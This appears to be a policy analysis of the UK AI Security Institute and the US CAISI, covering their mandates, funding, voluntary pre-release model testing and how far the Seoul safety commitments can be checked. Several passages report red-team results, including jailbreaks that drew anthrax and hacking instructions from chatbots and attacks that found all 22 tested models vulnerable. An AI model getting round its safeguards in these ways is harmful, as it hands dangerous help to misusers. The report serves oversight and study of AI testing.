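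Safeguard testing has continued throughout. In May 2024 AISI reported that even basic techniques could defeat the protections on the models it had tested. Kyle said in 2025 that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable. Satariano and Mozur's 2026 Arabic-language newspaper report on AISI, *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, described testers who got a chatbot to give step-by-step instructions for making anthrax. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT.

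These documents show which subjects AISI studies, but they do not reliably show how it divides its effort among them. AISI states that it cannot publish its full methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it omits the details of its dual-use science work from the agenda.

### The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Vice President Harris announced the American institute two days later. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and methods of measurement. The institute's job was to help carry out the testing and guidance work that the order had given to the department.

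Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the order had not created it. But it no longer had the policy it was set up to serve, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The Commerce Department's announcement gave CAISI these main tasks:

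- help industry develop voluntary standards, especially for the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and assess the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
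- work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods of evaluation;
- represent American interests abroad, guarding against foreign regulation of American technology that the government considers burdensome and unnecessary.

The last task has no counterpart in AISI's founding paper, in which the British government hoped AISI's evidence would lay the foundations for international governance of AI. American officials could use CAISI's expertise to argue against rules a foreign institute wanted.

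The White House gave CAISI more work in July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, its main statement of AI policy. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to assess the dangers of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. It was also to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censor their answers. CAISI was therefore taking on some questions of speech and bias, at least for Chinese models, while AISI was giving up such questions.

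CAISI's role had grown by May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The 2025 task list had mentioned only unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements also support testing in classified settings.

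An institute that serves as a main point of contact for industry learns a lot from companies, which would help it monitor them, but it also has to keep them willing to talk. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition. It does not list holding companies to their earlier promises as a purpose.

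### CAISI's legal basis and resources

Congress did not create CAISI. NIST traces the terms of CAISI's agreements to directives from the commerce secretary and to the AI Action Plan. A later administration could replace both, as Trump replaced Biden's order, so CAISI is no more secure than AISI in this respect.

In 2024, before the AI Safety Institute was renamed, a Senate bill called the Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the institute into law. A House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have set up a similar centre at NIST under a name that, like the institute's later one, left out "safety". Committees approved both bills, but Congress passed neither before its term ended in January 2025.

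Both bills relied on voluntary cooperation by developers. Enacting either one would have made the institute harder to close or redirect, but would not have given it any power to demand a model. Permanence would still have had some value, because a developer is less likely to ignore a critical evaluator it expects to deal with for years.

CAISI also has much less money than AISI. Satariano and Mozur reported that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026, compared with £360 million of government backing for AISI, but the AISI figure appears to cover several years. AISI's £66 million a year is a fairer comparison. At the exchange rate they used, that is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much as CAISI receives.

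The gap in capacity is probably smaller than the gap in funding, because experts from other agencies take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. But these experts have other duties, which would compete with work that only CAISI wants done, such as checking over several years whether a company keeps its promises.

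Chris Fall was CAISI's director when it announced the May 2026 agreements. The table compares the two bodies.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Source of mandate | Policy paper of 2023 and later ministerial decisions | Directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan |
| Main risks studied | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, crime, loss of control, manipulation | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, security of foreign models |
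| Bias and speech | Outside its focus since February 2025 | Studies political influence and censorship in Chinese models |
| Position on regulation | Informs British policy | Guards against foreign rules it considers burdensome |
| Funding | £66 million a year in mid-2026, before the extra £120 million | About $10 million in 2026 |

### Did the renamings mark a retreat from safety?

Outside observers disagreed about the British change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated it as a change of strategy. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the partnership with the defence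 laboratory signalled a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own vulnerabilities could be dangerous.

The published record supports the government's account of AISI better than the idea of a retreat. AISI tested for misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control before February 2025 and continued afterwards with more staff. The OECD is right that the work on crime is an addition, but it overlooks the subject AISI gave up. As for AI Now's concern, testing a model with defence scientists is different from deploying it in defence. The partnership could still affect accountability, since findings that involve defence scientists may be harder to publish.

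The change went deeper at CAISI. Its new instructions were to promote American competitiveness as well as security, and to guard against regulation. Its published work shifted in the same direction. In 2024 the American institute and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, examining its biological and cyber capabilities and its safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones, covering cost and performance as well as security flaws and repetition of Chinese government narratives.

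Yet testing continued, with more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026, which suggests that the US government had not given up on examining its own companies' models. Satariano and Mozur reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules similar in some respects to the British approach.

The American change could affect the pledges most through its choice of risks. Under the 2025 announcement, CAISI is to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples do not include loss of control, one of the two severe risks that ministers singled out at Seoul. That does not rule out work on loss of control, but CAISI has a weaker instruction to study it than AISI does.

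### Do the mandates mention the summit pledges?

AISI's founding paper refers to the Bletchley Park summit several times, each time to support the institute's testing work. It cites the agreement there that safety is a shared responsibility, the plan to share test results with other countries, and the companies' earlier promise of access. The government did not ask AISI to record who had kept their promises.

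Later documents follow the same pattern. In its May 2024 progress report, AISI listed its partnerships with the American and Canadian institutes on joint testing, standards and research under the heading "Operationalising the Bletchley Declaration". Kyle did not mention the Seoul commitments in his 2025 speech, statement or letter, although developers had made them less than a year before.

The research agenda lists three ways AISI hopes to have an effect: informing governments, helping to develop international standards, and acting as an independent technical partner to developers. The work on standards comes closest to the pledges, because AISI wants developers to adopt the practices it identifies. But encouraging a company to adopt a practice is different from publicly reporting that it has failed to follow one.

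AISI's role as a technical partner could even make it harder to hold developers to their pledges. AISI tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards and helps fix them. If it later had to judge whether those safeguards met a Seoul commitment, it would in part be judging the results of its own advice. Auditors face a similar problem when they work as consultants to the companies they audit.

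Neither the June 2025 task list nor the AI Action Plan charges CAISI with checking the pledges, either. The plan also criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. Officials who hold that view have little reason to ask CAISI to police loosely worded international promises.

Ministers could nevertheless give AISI the task without new legislation. Kyle needed only an instruction to make it a leading tester of models from every country, and ministers could similarly instruct it to publish a yearly comparison of developers' conduct with their Seoul commitments. The US commerce secretary could direct CAISI to do the same for American companies. This would not necessarily conflict with CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation, since the companies made the commitments themselves. Neither order would oblige developers to hand over the evidence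 needed for the comparison.

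## How does voluntary testing before release work, and what can a developer refuse?

A developer that lets AISI or CAISI test an unreleased model also controls which version they receive, how closely they can examine it and how long they have it. A company can fall anywhere between full cooperation and open refusal, and outsiders can rarely tell where.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed in 2025, is the fullest public account of the procedure. In one example from late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and published a report on their findings.

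### The agreement

Testing usually starts with a memorandum of understanding, a written and normally non-binding agreement on how two organisations will work together. The American institute announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after public release, and it would work with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements.

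CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, citing Euronews, reported that officials did not disclose which terms had changed. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same month.

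Microsoft also has an agreement with AISI, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

CAISI's announcements cover five of the 11 American signatories of the Seoul commitments, leaving out Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, among others. The announcements give no deadline for handing over a model and do not define a "major" one, so an outsider cannot use them to tell whether a company that withholds a new model has broken its agreement.

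### The choice of model

AISI concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It must judge this before testing a model, so it has relied on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them. AISI accepts that this approach could miss some dangerous models. The approach works less well for a model like o1, which improved partly by using more computing power while answering.

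Ideally, AISI would test a model several times: when it first outperforms existing models during training, after a major update such as the addition of web search, and when outsiders find a new way to improve its performance. An institute can follow public updates without the developer's help, but it only knows what is happening in a training run if the developer tells it.

### The version supplied and the depth of access

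Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block harmful answers. These safeguards make it harder for testers to find out what a model can do. If a model declines to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse.

AISI asks for both the version of a model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off. Its testers can then measure what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how much effort a user would need to get the same help from the public version. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

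A separate matter is how far testers can see inside the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access. The tester asks questions and sees only the answers.
- Grey-box access. The tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it assigns to possible next words.
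- White-box access. The tester can examine the model's weights, its design, its training data and the records of its development.

AISI's requests don't correspond to a single level of access. It asks for a helpful-only model, from which testers can learn a great deal even if they see only its answers. It also asks for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples and can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Testers can do this through the developer's own systems without holding the weights. Neither *Early lessons* nor NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions full white-box access.

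AISI also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and the results of the developer's own tests. These help its testers notice when they are getting weaker performance from a model than the developer did. In the o1 test, for example, the version supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

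### The days allowed

AISI has worked towards three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next:

- Light. Automated tests cover many subjects quickly. They take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.
- Standard. Staff adapt their methods to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards and study individual answers. This takes one to two weeks.
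- Elevated. Experts examine the model in depth, and AISI may run experiments that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

The automated tests include written questions and practical tasks. A second AI system marks the written answers using experts' instructions. In one common type of practical task, the model has to find a piece of hidden text, called a "flag", on a target computer. AISI then compares the results with those of people or other models. In the o1 test, the comparison models included GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

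The light tier is the system's weak point. If automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nothing prompts AISI to look harder, and AISI considers it an open question how often this would happen. A developer that allows only a few days for testing gets the least reliable kind of test.

AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting its report before the model arrives. The draft sets out the kinds of claims its staff expect to make, and preparing this way makes it harder to adjust the method afterwards to suit a result. AISI also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but did not yet know how similar the two would have to be.

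### Confidentiality and the report

Both sides have secrets to protect. For the developer, even the existence of an unreleased model may be commercially sensitive. AISI gives each main company and each test its own code name, and shares information only with named staff who need it.

AISI in turn wants to keep its test questions from the developer. It asks for guarantees that the developer will not log what testers type, since a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to do well on them. For the same reason, when AISI reports a weakness, it tries to give enough detail for a fix without revealing its whole method. It was still working out how to share findings that touch on national security.

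AISI aims to report to the developer before release. The developer then decides what to fix and whether to go ahead. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before it released the model on 5 December 2024, and published their report on 18 December. Customers had the model for almost two weeks before they could read the results.

The public report was quite detailed. It included, for example, the American institute's finding that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The institutes called their findings preliminary. They examined the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but did not report on its safeguards, although they had done so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier.

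### How testing had changed by late 2026

Testing has become more routine since then. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

The public learns less about the American tests than it did in 2024. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to an Associated Press story that Head Topics ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Chris Fall had resigned as director after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

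Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money.

### The White House testing framework

A second American arrangement now exists alongside CAISI's agreements. It rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which appears on the government's website as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would work as follows:

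1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
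4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two and still be within the order's terms.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. By AISI's estimates, 14 days would be just enough for a light test and its report. Thirty days would be enough for a standard test but could cut an elevated one short. The comparison is rough because AISI's tests cover more subjects than the American benchmark.

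The framework's tests are cybersecurity assessments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A model that was poor at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology might not count as a covered model. CAISI's agreements could still apply to it, since they concern national security risks more generally. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

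A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would follow the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might have to choose between following the framework and letting AISI test its models.

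Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or reveal whether the company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company could therefore decline testing without disclosing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

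Other critics accept that some technical detail should be secret but object to how much else is kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure, such as computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

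### What can a developer withhold?

A developer can limit its cooperation at every stage of voluntary testing. The table lists the main ways it can do this, though a particular agreement might rule some of them out.

| Stage | What the developer can do | What the institute loses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Decline to sign, or work with one country's institute and not another's | Any view of the model before release |
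| Choice of model | Offer some models and keep others back, including those used only by its own staff | Knowledge of what the company's best model can do |
| Version | Supply only the version with safeguards, or an early version | The means to tell inability from refusal, or confidence that the results apply to the released model |
| Depth of access | Allow questions and answers only, without fine-tuning | Evidence of abilities that ordinary questions miss |
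| Time | Hand the model over a few days before launch | Expert testing, and time for a fix |
| Background information | Keep back its own test results and details of its safeguards | A check on whether the tests are getting the most out of the model |
| Report | Insist on confidentiality, or release the model without acting on the findings | Public pressure on the company |

A developer that refuses access before release delays testing but does not always prevent it. Once the model is public, an institute can test it as an ordinary customer, but only with the safeguards in place. It cannot do this with models that a company uses only internally, and it may not know that they exist.

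A developer can also treat the two institutes differently. AISI has already faced the withholding of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The access complaints of 2024

AISI had trouble getting early access from the start. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had not let it test their newest models before release. Google DeepMind had allowed it some access. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had presented early access as one of the summit's achievements.

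The companies' reasons seem to have been partly practical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to do. The Financial Times had reported in February that companies wanted to know more about what AISI's tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if they found a risk. These were reasonable questions to ask a three-month-old institute, and the Bletchley testing statement had left them open. But a company that wanted to delay testing could have asked them too.

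Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic gave AISI the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, the agreements with the American institute followed in August, and the o1 test took place by the end of the year. This suggests that the companies had not firmly decided to refuse access. Still, until then AISI could only keep asking, and the pressure on the companies came from journalists.

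### Why do developers cooperate?

One reason developers agree to testing is that they get free expertise. AISI's specialists in defeating safeguards give developers a second opinion on theirs. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

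Some of that expertise is hard to get elsewhere. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it generally cannot see classified intelligence about what terrorists or hostile states are trying to do. Government testers can use that intelligence to judge which of a model's answers would matter. This is probably the institutes' strongest attraction for developers, and it should grow as models approach abilities that only governments fully understand.

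Developers also agree to testing because it can help their reputation. A company can tell customers and politicians that government scientists examined its model before launch. It gains some credit for this whatever the tests found, especially if the results stay confidential, because many people will mistake a test for an endorsement. AISI has tried to prevent that mistake by stressing that its tests do not certify a model as safe.

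Developers may also hope to avoid stricter rules, which were a real possibility in the spring of 2026. An early, unsigned draft of the June order would have made testing mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Axios noted that the three agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the administration was considering government clearance for new models. The timing does not prove that the companies signed for this reason, and negotiations had presumably begun earlier. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could mean that it values CAISI's work or that it prefers a tester to a regulator.

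This last motive, avoiding legislation, is weaker for a company acting alone than it may seem, because if cooperation prevents a law, every developer benefits, including those that refuse tests. A small developer might reasonably leave cooperation to its larger rivals. OpenAI or Google could not rely on others in this way, because a refusal by either could itself lead to a law.

### What does cooperation cost?

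The most obvious drawback of testing before release is delay. Developers release models within weeks of one another, and a model that leads the field in May could be ordinary by August. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the June order, argued that the 90 days in the earlier draft were longer than a whole product cycle. Testing an early version while the developer finishes the product shortens the delay, but that version isn't exactly what the public will use.

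Leaks are less likely but could do much more harm. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test ends. They found that developers restrict access because of such concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Google supported the project, which studied private evaluators rather than government bodies, so it is only indirect evidence about AISI and CAISI. But a helpful-only model would be valuable to a criminal no matter who lost it, and the deeper access that makes a test more reliable also increases the damage a leak could do.

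A company may also be wary of the government. Tom's Hardware quoted Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that giving officials a say in early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

Testing may also reveal a weakness in the model. If the developer learns of it early and in private, the finding may save money, because fixing a weakness before launch costs less than dealing with a scandal afterwards. If the finding arrives in the last week, the company has to postpone the launch or go ahead with a written warning on file, which a court or legislator might later read.

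### When is refusal the better choice?

A purely self-interested developer will refuse a test when the costs of cooperating exceed the benefits plus the penalty it expects for refusing. To take an invented example, suppose a test would cost a company £10 million in delayed sales, and the company would pay another £5 million to avoid the risk of leaks and bad findings. If the expertise and good publicity are worth £8 million, the company loses £7 million by taking part, so it will agree only if it expects a penalty of more than £7 million for refusing. If a rival is about to launch and the cost of delay rises to £30 million, the penalty has to exceed £27 million. A company could therefore cooperate for years and then stop without any change in its attitude to safety.

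Developers are probably tempted to cooperate minimally more often than to refuse outright. A developer that gives an institute only the public version of a model, for only three days, avoids most of the delay and risk and can still announce that the government tested the model. The institute's staff would know how little they had received, but they could lose access to the next model if they complained publicly. However, CAISI has frequently had access to models with reduced safeguards, which is evidence that developers do not always limit their cooperation in this way.

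The penalty for refusing has probably risen in the United States. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the testing framework is voluntary in name only. Conner, who wrote that analysis, also wrote *The Many Open Questions*. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

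Their argument about the pressure on companies is persuasive, but neither case shows the government punishing a developer for refusing a test. The government acted against Anthropic after security fears about its models, and Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Under the order, a developer can therefore still refuse to take part, but it would have to consider what else the government might do to it.

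Developers may soon have another way to show that outsiders are checking their work. In a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026, leading companies promised internal controls and independent auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that they now planned to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that a committee to assess their compliance would meet by 31 January 2027. A company with a respected private auditor would damage its reputation less by refusing a government test. It would still miss out on the government's classified knowledge, which a private auditor may not have.

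Developers may be most tempted to refuse testing when it matters most. Under commitment IV of the Seoul commitments, a company must halt if it cannot keep a model's risks within the thresholds it has set. An outside test could therefore force the company to abandon a model that is close to a threshold, while testing a harmless model would take little more than time. A cautious developer would still want expert help with a model near a threshold, since an accident could ruin the company, but a developer that is short of money or about to lose its lead might prefer not to find out how risky its model is.

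## Which of the Seoul commitments can an institute check?

An institute, like anyone else, can check what a developer has published. With access to a model, it can also test some of the developer's claims about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. For other promises, the only evidence is in the developer's records, and where a developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, an outsider may be unable to prove a breach.

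### What would show a breach, and who has the evidence?

**Commitment I** is a promise to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The clearest breach would be releasing a model without any assessment, and the developer's dated test records would show this. Outsiders usually see only the model card, the developer's summary of a new model's tests and limits. If there is no card, the company may have skipped the tests or run them and published nothing. AISI asks developers for their own results, so it could sometimes tell which had happened.

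AISI would learn less about tests run during training, although a model can already do harm at that stage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse inside the company, theft of the model and harmful actions by autonomous systems as risks that arise before public release.

**Commitment II** has a part that anyone can check, since developers must publish their thresholds, explain them and give examples. They must also track whether a model has reached one, and an institute can test that for itself if the wording allows. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds in companies' frameworks. Those for biological weapons include:

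- OpenAI: the model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic, in the policy then in force: the model "significantly" helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such a weapon.
- G42: the model enables someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon.
- Google DeepMind: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

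AISI could test a model against OpenAI's threshold by giving one group of beginners the model and another group only older tools, then comparing their results. But under the commitments, OpenAI decides how much help is "meaningful". Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of expected harm, which depends on what the model can do and how many people would try to misuse it. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores, according to METR. An outsider can repeat a benchmark, but the company chooses the benchmark and the score that counts as dangerous.

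A company could even set a threshold that no model would reach for years and still not clearly break commitment II.

**Commitment III** concerns safeguards. A reader can check whether a framework explains how the company will choose them, and testers can check whether they work. Testing safeguards is what AISI does best, but a successful attack is evidence of a breach only when the developer has claimed a particular level of protection and the test contradicts it. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to defeat safeguards or get models to perform illicit tasks, and that all 22 models were vulnerable. If every successful attack were a breach, every developer in that sample would have committed one.

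AISI did not name the 22 models, so readers could not match the results to signatories. It has since published results for named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Testing a model would reveal almost nothing about the security of its weights. To check that, an inspector would need to see the company's computer systems and staff controls.

**Commitment IV** requires a developer to set out what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold, and not to proceed unless it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. An institute can check the first part by reading the developer's framework. To prove a breach of the second, it would have to show that a model had reached the threshold, that the company judged its safeguards inadequate, and that it carried on anyway. Tests could help show that the model had reached the threshold. Evidence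 of what the company's decision-makers believed would be in minutes, emails and staff memories. A company that sincerely underestimated the risk would have kept the commitment as written.

Even when a company does stop, its claim is hard to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anyone can see that the model is not on sale, but only people with access to OpenAI's systems can confirm that training stopped, for how long and why. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Those decisions "may be reviewed" with a group of OpenAI's own advisers, under the oversight of a board committee.

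**Commitment V** is a promise to keep investing in risk management. The evidence would be budgets and staff numbers, but the signatories set no minimum, so almost any spending would satisfy the commitment.

**Commitment VI** requires internal governance with clear roles and enough resources. An organisation chart can show who is responsible for stopping a release, but not whether that person could do so under commercial pressure. It also requires companies to keep the first five commitments, so a company that breaks any of those breaks Commitment VI too.

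**Commitment VII** covers openness about all of this. Readers can see what a company has published, but the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets make it hard to object to what it has left out. The company should share the withheld detail with its home government as appropriate, and that government knows what it has received. For the 11 American signatories, that is the US government, so CAISI is better placed than AISI to learn if they have failed to share.

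**Commitment VIII** is the easiest to check and to keep. A company may answer that outsiders play no part, so it breaks the promise only if it gives no explanation.

The table sorts these promises by the kind of access that a checker needs. Most of the commitments appear in more than one row.

| How to check | Promises | What would show a breach | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public documents | Publish a framework that sets out thresholds (II), safeguards (III) and procedures (IV); report publicly (VII); explain the role of outsiders (VIII) | A missing or late document, or one without a required part | Anyone |
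| With access to the model | Notice when a model reaches a threshold (II); apply safeguards that work as described (III) | A test result that contradicts the developer's claim | The institute, if it has the right version and enough time |
| Only inside the company | Assess risks before and during training (I); protect the weights (III); follow the procedure for halting (IV); provide money, staff and governance (V, VI) | Test logs, security records, minutes, budgets or testimony from staff | The developer and its employees |
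| Not checkable, because the developer sets the standard | Choose a suitable threshold (II); judge the remaining risk (IV); act "as appropriate" (I, II, VII) | Little short of the company contradicting itself | No outsider |

Commitment IV matters most if a model becomes dangerous, but everything in it except the written procedure falls in the last two rows of the table. An institute that assesses only what it can check would therefore base most of a developer's score on documents.

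### How many signatories published a framework?

The most precise promise is to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All 12 are among the 20 signatories (counting Google DeepMind as Google). The eight signatories not on METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai).

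Some of the eight may have an excuse. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that had stopped competing at the frontier could argue that it had nothing to assess. A company may also have published a document that METR did not count as a framework. But each of the eight had made a promise with a deadline and could have explained itself with little effort.

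METR also looked for nine common elements in the 12 frameworks. The table lists the six most relevant to the commitments. METR did not match these elements to the commitments, so the last column is approximate.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | As a share of all 20 signatories | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 45% | II |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | 60% | III |
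| Security of model weights | 11 | 55% | III |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% | IV |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% | IV |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | 60% | VI and VIII |

Commitment IV covers both development and deployment, so a complete framework would specify when the company will halt each. METR counted six companies, 30 per cent of the signatories, whose frameworks did this: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

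These figures show only whether a framework contained a given element. METR did not grade the element's quality or check whether the company followed it. Cohere, for example, counts as having a framework, but the risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. The signatories had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and it is debatable whether Cohere's qualifies. METR is not neutral about the value of such policies, because it introduced the idea in 2023, but that is no reason to doubt its count, which anyone can repeat from the published texts.

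AISI could have made the same count without asking developers for anything. Its list of posts ran to late October 2026, and no title or summary in it is about whether a signatory had kept its commitments.

### What do the scorekeepers measure?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the quality of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

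Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and most did not say clearly which capabilities would make them pause development. The second omission is directly relevant to commitment IV. The criteria come from mature industries and require more than the signatories promised at Seoul, so a score of 35 per cent does not mean that a company broke 65 per cent of its promises.

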